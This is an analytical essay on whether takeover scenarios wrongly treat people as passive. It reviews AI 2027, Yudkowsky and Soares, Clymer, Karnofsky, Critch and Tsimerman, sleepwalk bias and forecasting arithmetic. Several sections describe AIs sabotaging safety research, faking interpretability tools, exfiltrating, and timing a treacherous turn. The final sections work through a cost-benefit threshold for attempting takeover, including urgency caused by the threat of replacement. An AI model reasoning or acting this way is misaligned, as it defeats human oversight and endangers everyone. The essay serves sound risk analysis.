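# Would people fail to resist an AI takeover? The "people are NPCs" objection to AI extinction scenarios

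## The objection that takeover stories treat people as passive

An AI takeover is an event, or a slow process, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will. It could end in extinction, the death of all humans, or in disempowerment, where people survive but lastingly lose the ability to decide their own future. Predicting extinction is therefore a stronger claim than predicting a takeover. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer from September 2026, mentions a future in which people cede control to machines until they no longer understand where they are heading, and another in which AI systems keep people as pets. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual argument for expecting a takeover in three steps before listing the gaps she saw in it. First, if people build superhuman AI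 systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they will steer towards outcomes. Second, those outcomes will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such systems would be able to take control of the future, either fast, through superior technology and scheming, or gradually, because more power and resources would go to them than to people.

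A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and it need not be hostile to people. Grace gives the example of a system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might earn good money for a while, gain influence, and then pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. According to the Hindustan Times, AI models in laboratories have learned power-seeking behaviour and taken steps to avoid shutdown, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. A rogue AI is one that operates outside the control of those responsible for it, whatever its goals are.

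Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem*, an essay that presents AI as an extreme danger, extends the idea to economic, scientific and military ability, and expects AI of human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. That is a fair answer to the doubt about whether machines can be smarter than people, but it does not address Pinker's point about experiment, which applies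 to any claim that a superintelligence could carry out a worldwide attack it had never been able to rehearse.

None of Grace's three steps mentions what people do in the meantime. Critics think the argument depends heavily on this omission, and "people are NPCs" is a nickname for their complaint. A non-player character, or NPC, is a video game character that follows a script and does not act for itself, such as a shopkeeper who keeps offering potions while the village burns. The phrase has no known author. Critics who use it mean that takeover stories treat the AI as the only player and all eight billion people as NPCs.

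Barnett (2023) made an early and careful version of this objection in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, where he criticized "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One of his examples is a story that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022. In it, a malicious actor uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to found a cult to get itself freed, and a medical AI hacks a computing cluster. The public forgets each incident as quickly as an oil spill. The researcher Stefan Schubert commented at the time that this was implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't fear a wave of them after one happens, but that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them differently.

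Barnett also traced where the assumption came from. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI extinction, described a small team that builds "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI able to reprogram itself. He expected the resulting jump in ability to take weeks or hours. People in that story are passive because they have had nothing to react to. Barnett argues that AI has instead arrived in public, over years, with hearings, summits and open letters. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* similarly criticizes stories that depend on a single moment that changes everything, since real breakthroughs, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, took years of work before and after the famous day.

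At least one takeover scenario has since made its assumption about the public explicit. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, has superintelligent systems sideline people and later kill them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* defends the scenario's forecast that the public will stay fairly calm even when advanced hacker AIs exist, with just 4% of people answering AI when Gallup asks in 2027 which problem matters most. It argues that the most frightening capabilities will stay secret and that the Gallup poll's results are hard to shift. The forecast may be wrong, but it is a deliberate prediction about people rather than an oversight, and it can be checked in 2027.

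### Three claims that share one name

A critic who says "people aren't NPCs" may mean that people would stop anyone from building dangerous AI, that people would fight back once attacked, or that people's defences would improve as AI does. These are separate arguments, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

*People will try to make ASI*, an essay in dialogue form (ASI is artificial superintelligence), gives the prevention claim to a character named Bob:

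1. If AI is going to be dangerous by some date, the danger will become obvious and widely accepted years before that date.
2. Once people accept the danger, they will stop developing stronger AI.
3. So nobody will build an AI that could take over.

Bob's reasons are that a takeover requires frightening capabilities, that small catastrophes come before large ones, and that no one wants to die. He can accept all three of Grace's steps and still deny the condition they depend on. A reply to Bob therefore has to be about companies, voters and governments, not about how easily a superintelligence would win a war.

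His opponent Alice duly talks about those. Against the first premise she says that AI companies have every incentive to believe their products safe, that people get used to each advance within months, and that a clever enough AI might hide its misalignment for as long as anyone could still punish it. Against the second, she expects governments to treat a sign of danger as a reason to get there before their rivals. Developers, for their part, could respond to a failed safety test by training the model until it passes, which may only teach it to fool the test. And a real stop would have to limit hardware as well as training. (The most demanding version, a full halt, is a worldwide stop to the development of more capable AI with no major developer exempt.)

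Most of this is reasoning about motives, and it does not show that people would fail. But recent events give Alice some support. Barnett saw President Biden's executive order on AI safety as one clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserves. *People will try to make ASI* can cite the order's repeal, which the concern that produced it did not prevent, and the defeat of SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law.

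The resistance claim starts later, after the dangerous AI exists:

1. To take over, an AI must do large things in the physical world.
2. People would notice those things while they could still interfere.
3. People would then fight back, with means that work.
4. So the takeover would fail.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) comes close to this objection. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then "two or three vague paragraphs" on how everybody dies. He says we can safely assume that the smarter player will win at chess, even if we don't know how, but not in the physical world, where hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks a coordinated worldwide operation could not escape detection.

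To answer Kaveh, a defender of the scenarios has to show that an AI could hide its preparations, wait until resistance no longer mattered, or win despite resistance. Whether companies are racing is irrelevant to this objection. Grace's gradual route also undercuts the first premise. If people hand an AI one function after another because it does the job better, there may never be an attack to repel. Kaveh's conclusion is also about near-total extinction, within the decade and the foreseeable future. The bottlenecks that make it hard to kill everyone are a weaker obstacle to an AI that only needs to end up in charge.

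That leaves the defence claim:

1. Progress in AI raises the abilities of defenders as well as those of the most advanced system.
2. Defenders will put the new abilities to use in time.
3. So an AI that attempts a takeover will face a world much harder to attack than today's.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this objection to *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the leading AI in the scenario races ahead while everyone else's defences barely improve. The dispute here is about relative speed. A defender of the scenario can agree that defences will improve but still think that the leading AI will improve faster, that hospitals and power companies will install the improvements late, or that the AI systems people rely on for protection will be misaligned in the same way as the one they fear.

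Critics tend to offer all three claims together, as a general reassurance that people would do something. The claims can serve as fallbacks for each other, but their strongest versions can't all be true. AI-built defences depend on continued AI progress, but under the prevention claim, people would stop that progress. Someone who is very confident in future defences also has less reason to support a halt now.

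### Sleepwalk bias

The idea behind all three predates the current argument about AI. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that when people predict the future, they often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster and assume that everyone will sleepwalk into it. He cites Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to act to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug. He says that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

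He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend line takes less mental effort than working out how people will try to change it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings.

Commenters soon gave examples of people failing to avert disaster. Diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis before the First World War, and did not. Hitler's generals did not talk him out of invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still at war with Britain. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its lifeboats left with empty seats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that the authorities had the business cycle under control. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk. His claim was about averages, that people think sleepwalking happens more often than it does. The examples would be evidence of an opposite bias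 only if forecasters had expected people to act and had been wrong.

One commenter pointed out that testing for sleepwalk bias would require gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, which is hard to do. Nobody in the exchange had such a sample, so the arguments on both sides relied on a handful of chosen cases. Even a represent­ative sample couldn't include a human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

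Schubert declined to endorse the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law", quoted by a commenter, that humanity always finds a way around a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. He treated the bias as a *pro tanto* reason to worry somewhat less, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, so people may still be too optimistic overall. He allowed that researchers on existential risk might have already corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warned against using it as an excuse to relax, because optimistic forecasts can be as self-defeating as gloomy ones.

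He also listed circumstances in which real sleepwalking is more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast for people to react; it is unclear whether it will come, or it is hard for them to observe; it is visible but not vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change; conflict or free-riding gets in the way, as in 1914; or the problem proves technically harder than it looked. The first three keep people from seeing the disaster in time, and the last two keep them from responding effectively once they have seen it.

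Next to the item on obscurity, Schubert listed the financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence). People who believe in a takeover would say that most of the other items apply to AI too. Schubert's post therefore contains both the critics' best general argument and the cases where it is weakest. A critic who cites sleepwalk bias still has to show that AI resembles Y2K more than it resembles July 1914.

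### Warnings, predictions and a worked example

A warning, in Schubert's sense, is a claim that disaster will follow if nobody acts. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, given how people are likely to react. Much of the disagreement over AI extinction comes from people confusing the two.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They explicitly present these as possibilities people can work to avoid, and hope that publishing them will build support for prevention. The objection that people would respond therefore doesn't count against the paper, which is meant to prompt a response.

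Other cases are less clear. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, but El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review of that book and *AI 2027*, takes both to assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a better than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, but readers can't tell from the figure alone how much resistance he had already accounted for. Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Those assumptions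 surely include how people would respond.

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% if nobody acts. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that people do act, and that their action removes three quarters of the risk, leaving 12.5%. The overall risk is then

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 10% + 10% = 20%.

Someone who warns of a 50% risk and someone who predicts 20% can hold the same beliefs, because the warning gives the risk if nobody acts usefully, while the prediction includes the chance that people will. The NPC objection doesn't apply if the critic has mistaken a warning for a prediction, but it is strong if the person who gave the 50% figure meant it as a prediction, because that person has in effect set the chance of useful action at zero.

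Publishing the number can change what people do. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, describes this problem for climate scientists. Their dire forecasts prompt action that makes the dire outcomes less likely, but a forecast that accounted for this might calm people enough to stop the action. Schubert thought this effect might also explain why people predict disasters at all. Few listeners act on a mere warning, because everyone knows that somebody will do something. A flat prediction of doom moves more of them to act and, if it works, turns out to be false. So when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence that the danger was never real.

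With the figures above, a forecast can make itself wrong if the chance of action is twice the published risk. If forecasters publish 50%, action is certain and the true risk falls to 12.5%. If they publish 10%, action has only a 20% chance and the true risk is 42.5%. Both forecasts are wrong because people believed them. A commenter on the essay noted that this is less of a paradox than it looks, because some figure must remain correct after publication so long as the true risk varies smoothly with the published one. In this example that figure is about 29%, which gives a 57% chance of action and so a true risk of about 29%. Finding it in practice would require knowing how the public reacts to forecasts, and nobody knows that for AI. The essay suggests the simpler remedy of publishing conditional forecasts, one for a world that does nothing and others for particular responses, so that readers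 can see what the forecaster assumes about them.

The 20% figure assumed both that people would be very likely to act and that their action would work well. If they were certain to act but removed only a quarter of the danger, the risk would be 37.5%, nearly double. Barnett, who was confident that governments would regulate, admitted that they might take aggressive steps that are too badly designed to change the odds much. The claim that "people would do something" is therefore too broad to test. For people to avert a takeover by reacting to it, there has to be a warning, such as a "warning shot", a visible AI incident short of catastrophe. People then have to believe the warning, decide to respond, act together, and choose an action that works. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, all five would happen about a third of the time. People may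 get more than one try, which raises the odds, and the defences they build for ordinary reasons, such as against criminals or disease, don't depend on a warning.

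## What people do in published takeover scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the most detailed published takeover story, protesters, a whistleblower, members of Congress and foreign leaders all try to stop the dangerous AI. They fail in one of the story's two endings. *AI 2027* presents its plot as a best guess about the near future. It was written one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments and companies) and comments from more than 100 people.

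OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI models called Agent-1 to Agent-5 and uses each one to help build the next. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is a few months behind. The NPC complaint is about the "race" ending, in which the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Opposition begins long before anything goes visibly wrong. In late 2026, with many people afraid for their jobs, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, and rival American companies push for immediate regulation to slow it down. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's support. In August, a small group of officials works on a plan for responding to a rogue AI, and the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious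 is found. Diplomats consider a possible arms-control treaty for AI, but the White House would rather widen America's lead, and China's diplomatic overtures fail.

OpenBrain's safety team catches Agent-4 in September. Copies of the model get better at some safety research when random noise disrupts them, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3 until they know what is going on. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but all the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A footnote in *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught the model, so people do better at this point in the scenario than they might have.

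In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public had never heard of Agent-4, and the backlash is enormous. Congress subpoenas executives and officials, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem, up from 4% in the scenario's earlier Gallup poll. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, backs off when employees protest, and sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials instead.

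Worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government negotiated a last-minute treaty or sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes. The chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring, and the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The extra training makes the warning signs disappear but doesn't fix the problem.

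People lose influence quickly after the vote. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 supplies a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case, then wrongly reports that the thoughts are harmless. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' arguments about misalignment, offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them. By December Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It could try an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it lobbies instead. *AI 2027* calls December probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of staying in control.

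The rest of the takeover takes two and a half years. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country's military to arm against the other country. Both countries set up special zones for new factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 this successor kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

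Kaveh's complaint about "two or three vague paragraphs" is fair for the attack, which the scenario describes in one paragraph. But his argument that people would detect the physical build-up doesn't apply to this scenario, because everyone can see the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, displaced workers take high salaries to build the factories, and governments waive the rules. When the robot economy needs land where people live, it gets permission to use it.

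The NPC objection is wrong about *AI 2027*. If two committee members had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, which explores that possibility, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. The group behind the scenario doesn't endorse everything people do in that ending, but it does think slowing down was the better choice. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would have no reason to publish such a plan if it believed people could only watch.

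The accusation has more force from 2028 onwards. Congress had subpoenaed everyone involved, but the main text never returns to the hearings. It also skips the American presidential election of November 2028. Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system, although the safety team had found the kind of suspicious behaviour it was meant for. Russia, a nuclear power that had recently joined the calls for a pause, is presumably part of the "rest of the world" that watches the arms build-up "in horror". By 2029, according to the scenario, the AIs have captured people's political institutions, so most people wouldn't resist even if the AIs turned on them.

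AI 2027 gives reasons for this calm. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the government treats people who lose their jobs generously. Earlier scares about AI came to nothing, so the remaining critics look like cranks. AI 2027 also claims that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, because no ordinary lobbyist has ever talked an angry Congress, several foreign governments and the armed forces of two superpowers out of their objections within about a year. The plot only works if Agent-5 is much better at politics than that, as AI 2027 predicts, or if people lose interest for no stated reason.

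### Fighting the wrong enemy

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which people don't know what they are up against. An AI called Sable escapes the control of Galvanic, the company that made it, and secretly gathers money and influence. It then releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People respond vigorously, using AI to develop treatments and robots to replace sick workers. Both measures help Sable, because they give AI more computing power and more machines.

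Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario therefore depends on a deception holding for a long time against the world's doctors, virologists and intelligence services, not on people being passive. A sceptic would do better to challenge that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares must also think people can act on a warning, since they use the book to campaign for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

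In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, people fight one another. A model called U3 deceives its overseers, gets copies of itself out of the company, and helps start a war between the United States and China. Disease kills most of the population, but the AI keeps some of the survivors in enclosed habitats, so the takeover stops short of complete extinction. The armies are active, and the story is implausible only if the two governments would have seen through the manipulation that set them against each other.

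In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues mainly from numbers rather than telling a story. He says that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that if those copies worked together against people, they could win without being smarter than us, for instance by recruiting human allies and setting up bases that people couldn't easily attack. He expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to rebels, who can quickly go from quiet to fighting once they see a chance of success.

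Karnofsky's argument is about who would win a fight, and it is a useful reply to anyone who thinks a takeover needs magical technology. It leaves open whether people would allow hundreds of millions of AI copies to run or let them communicate freely. The prevention form of the NPC objection is about those decisions, so it can't be used to judge Karnofsky's essay.

### Resisting too late

In the first scenario in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, nobody means any harm. Humanoid robots become common in 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People befriend them, and a growing number of places give them legal rights. AI systems begin as advisers to politicians who promise to approve whatever they advise, and some later hold office themselves. From 2030, robots take over nearly all paid work. They become the main consumers and the majority of voters, and solar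 panels replace farmland because they are more profitable than crops.

People protest only at this point, when they have no economic or political power left and the robots greatly outnumber them. The machines quickly kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve within a few years.

The people in this scenario are passive when it matters. They give robots political rights while they still have the votes to refuse, only because robots are good company and the economic figures look healthy. The ending also depends on people everywhere abandoning farming. A country that kept farming and refused to let robots vote would prevent that ending unless its neighbours' machines overran it, and the scenario doesn't explain why no such country survives. The scenario is more convincing as an account of disempowerment than of extinction, since a few holdouts could survive with very little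 say over the future.

In another of their scenarios, resistance leads to the deaths. A robotics company launches an unauthorised attack on a foreign country, then distracts its own government with a covert cyberattack. The government traces the cyberattack to the company and responds with military force. This frightens other robotics companies, and civil wars break out in many countries. One company secretly develops a biological weapon, releases it and tries to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die. The government notices the threat, identifies the culprit and fights back in time to interfere, which is most of what the resistance claim requires.

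In a third scenario, states program their drone fleets to strike back automatically when a rival crosses a red line, and small incidents escalate into a war that kills almost everyone. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult, and trying makes them look weak to their voters. Neither of these wars is a takeover, because no AI gains lasting control of anything. But they show that human action can also do harm, while critics who say that people would do something tend to imagine helpful actions.

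One unusual scenario is about AI that is worse than people at most things. A fictional company called Vastum replaces architects, then other professionals, with chatbots that do the job badly but cheaply. Architects protest, academics and journalists point out the damage, and opposition to AI becomes a popular cause on the left. The opposition fails because the technology companies control the news and social media, and both main parties have money in AI. Planes crash, power cuts spread, and the companies blame someone else. Then an AI warning system mistakes a cloud of escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war, which leaves the survivors in the Stone Age.

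No AI schemes or ends up in charge, so this scenario too is a collapse rather than a takeover. The author, who is sceptical of most extinction scenarios, thinks it very unlikely, partly because a massive public backlash would lead to regulation long before the end. To keep the plot going, he had to assume an extreme turn towards oligarchy that could withstand democratic pressure. He has applied the NPC objection to his own story and thinks it nearly fatal. He also argues that his story requires less advanced technology than the usual ones, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people.

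| Scenario | What people notice | What they do | Why they lose | Are they passive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Signs of sabotage, then a leaked memo | Protest, subpoena, demand a pause, set up oversight | A 6–4 vote, fear of China, then political capture | No in 2027; largely yes from 2028 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A disease, but not its maker | Turn to AI and robots for help | Their remedies strengthen the AI | No, but they are deceived |
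| Clymer | A hostile foreign power | Go to war | They fight each other | No, but they are deceived |
| Karnofsky | Some warning signs | Left open | Huge numbers of AIs working together | The essay doesn't reach the question |
| Critch and Tsimerman, machine economy | Robots taking over work and politics | Accept it, then protest and fight | They have already lost their power | Yes, until too late |
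| Critch and Tsimerman, company war | An attack by a domestic company | Trace it and send in the military | The fighting leads to a biological attack | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, drone war | Escalating clashes | Some leaders try to back down | Automation and fear of looking weak | Partly |
| The Vastum story | Bad buildings, crashes, power cuts | Protest and publish criticism | Companies control media and politics | No, but they are shut out |

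### Whether the stories run too smoothly

A related complaint is that hardly anything goes wrong for the AI, whereas large projects in real life run into delays and accidents. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people keep believing Agent-5's lies, two misaligned AIs keep their bargain with each other, and an unrehearsed worldwide attack succeeds on the first attempt.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes much of this. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, but the essay gives only its author's opinion. The author admires the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth", and lists events that could interrupt it, including a war over Taiwan, tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, drastic regulation by Congress, and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal.

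He defends the omission by arguing that some surprise is likely, but any particular surprise is unlikely. Adding a few strange events would make the story's overall strangeness more realistic but its details less so.

Suppose there are ten possible disruptions, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one probably will. But the chance that a particular one happens, such as a war over Taiwan, and the other nine don't is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. A scenario with no disruptions is nine times as likely as any scenario with one specific disruption, so it can be the best single guess even though it is probably wrong.

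The same reasoning explains the early date. Surprises can slow AI down by more than they can speed it up, so MIRI's author thinks that in the single most likely story people lose control at the end of 2027, while the middle of the range is around 2030 or 2031. He predicts that readers will look back on the scenario as too fast, and wishes the warning about this had been more prominent.

This is a good answer to complaints about the dates but a weaker one to the NPC objection, because the arithmetic treats disruptions as independent accidents, while one act of human resistance can make the next more likely. A first scare may lead to a law that creates inspectors, who then find the next problem, and voters who have been frightened once may react faster the second time. Leaving out these connected responses could change who wins as well as when.

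The author, however, expects a more realistic scenario to go worse for people. He predicts "less 'waking up'" than in *AI 2027*, along with weaker security and more confusion. In his version of August 2027, AI agents try to escape their data centres and only alignment researchers care. When the *New York Times* publishes the leaked memo, serious people call it exaggerated. 20% of people name AI as the most important problem, which he takes as proof that the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. He thinks societies mostly change their minds gradually unless there is a big event. In his view, the slowdown ending is the one that relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

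Critics and this defender both want the story to include more surprises, but they disagree about whom the surprises would help. That may depend on the surprise. A war over Taiwan, for example, would slow AI development by sharply reducing the supply of advanced chips, but it would also ruin the chances of a treaty between the United States and China.

*AI 2027* has a single American leader, which MIRI's author considered very wrong given how close the real companies were. AI Futures Project changed this in its own later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. That probably makes stopping harder, since fear of a single rival two months behind was enough to persuade the committee to continue in *AI 2027*, and now the government would have to restrain three companies at home as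 well. The competition could also help people if one company's AI had reason to expose another's.

The speed of AI progress may matter more than any of these events. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. In the story, about two months pass between the memo's leak and the last month in which people might have kept control. At five times the speed, they would have less than two weeks, while at a fifth of the speed they would have about ten months, long enough for Congress to pass a law or for the committee to vote again.

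## Why an AI might wait until resistance would fail

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 lobbies the government rather than attempt a coup that people could probably still stop. Defenders of takeover scenarios answer the NPC objection in much the same way. They argue that an AI that can plan a takeover can also foresee that people will fight back, so it has no reason to attack while they would win. The attacks that do happen will mostly be ones the AI expects to succeed, which is why people look helpless at the end of these stories.

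The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. His definition, quoted in *Scheming AIs* (2023), begins, "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it to *King Lear*, in which the king divides his realm according to professions of love that last only while they are useful. If Bostrom is right, people can learn little from years of good behaviour about what an AI will do once it is strong enough to overcome resistance.

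*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how ordinary training might produce such an AI. Suppose a model has learned a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend, and knows that they are still training it. Scoring well helps with almost any such goal, because developers are more likely to trust and release a high-scoring model, and training changes it less. So the model behaves well while it expects to be penalised for behaving badly, and stops once it predicts that it can pursue its goal whatever people do. This is a hypothesis. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave after a certain date, and the behaviour often survived safety training, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop such a plan by itself.

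### What the AI has to weigh

Before attempting a takeover, a rational AI would consider both whether it could win and how winning compares with what it would get by not trying. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out this comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and refined it in a 2025 essay.

He starts with two sets of conditions that an AI must meet before the question arises. It has to be an agent that makes plans, carries them out, and considers takeover among its options. It also has to care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for extra computers that take an hour to hack.

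For an AI that meets both conditions, the decision depends on five things:

- how satisfied it would be with its best option other than takeover;
- how much it wants what a successful takeover would bring (its ambition);
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (its inhibitions);
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

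Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to move abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, whether she minds stealing, and how much she fears prison. Companies rely on all of these factors at once, so they don't need perfectly honest staff or unbreakable security.

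Carlsmith complains that the classic arguments for AI risk, including some of his own earlier work, skip most of this list. They assume an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failing, and if it has scruples about one method, it can use another. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has. Carlsmith points out that if the attempt carried even a 1% risk of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, taking over just to check again would look much less attractive.

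### The threshold for trying

The five factors can be reduced to one condition. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, W the value of not trying, and p the AI's estimate of its chance of success. Trying is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the AI tries only if that is more than W. Rearranged, and assuming that success is better than failure, the condition is

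p > (W − F)/(S − F).

If success (S) is worth 100 to the AI, failure (F) 0 and waiting (W) 30, attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 30%. The AI might therefore attack when it expected to lose, so the claim that an AI attacks only when it expects to win is too strong. But the condition does rule out attacks with very poor odds, which makes the attacks people face more dangerous than a random sample of possible attacks.

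The condition also supports the critics' case. Suppose people's defences are mediocre and would let this AI win one time in four. It still wouldn't try, because 25% is below its threshold. A critic who thinks people would resist therefore only has to show that they could lower the AI's odds enough to deter it, not that they would certainly win. Other changes could also raise the threshold. If failure were worse for the AI than losing everything, say F = −50, it would need a 53% chance. If its inhibitions reduced the value of success to 60, it would need 50%.

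Now suppose the AI expects its developer to replace it soon with a model that has different goals. Not attempting a takeover is then worth less to it, say W = 10, and the threshold falls to 10%. This AI attacks with a 25% chance of success, although the same defences deterred the patient AI. It has a 75% chance of failing and giving people a warning they would not otherwise have had.

This matters in practice because developers often replace their models. *How much overlap is there between the utility function of*, a question on the forum LessWrong about an imaginary model called GPT-n and its successor, describes the dilemma. GPT-n knows that a smarter model will arrive in about a year and would have a better chance of taking over, but would then pursue its own goals. *preparing for a warning shot* similarly suggests that a model expecting training to change its values might make a clumsy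 or partial takeover attempt before it is ready.

GPT-n has less reason to hurry if it expects its successor to want nearly the same things, because it can leave the takeover to the successor. Companies often train successive models in similar ways, so their goals could overlap a lot. A hurried attempt would warn people if it failed, but in the example one attempt in four succeeds. It would therefore be reckless to keep AIs desperate so that they reveal themselves early. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, think a desire for self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AIs and frustrate their goals.

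### When waiting pays

W includes the value of being able to try later, so an AI whose odds are improving has an extra reason to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 40% now and it expects 90% in a year. With S = 100 and F = 0, attacking now is worth 40. If there is a 20% risk that people will catch or replace it first, leaving it with nothing, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so it waits. If that risk is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 90 = 36, so it attacks now.

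The treacherous turn therefore requires the AI's prospects to improve faster than its time runs out. Critics can reasonably question whether they would, since people can also use the year to improve their defences. The AI may have to help them, because refusing useful work would reveal its intentions. Carlsmith hopes that early, weaker AIs will improve security and safety research before much stronger ones exist. But if the AI's abilities grow faster than the defences, its chance of success will eventually pass the threshold, and the bad odds that deterred it will only have delayed its attempt.

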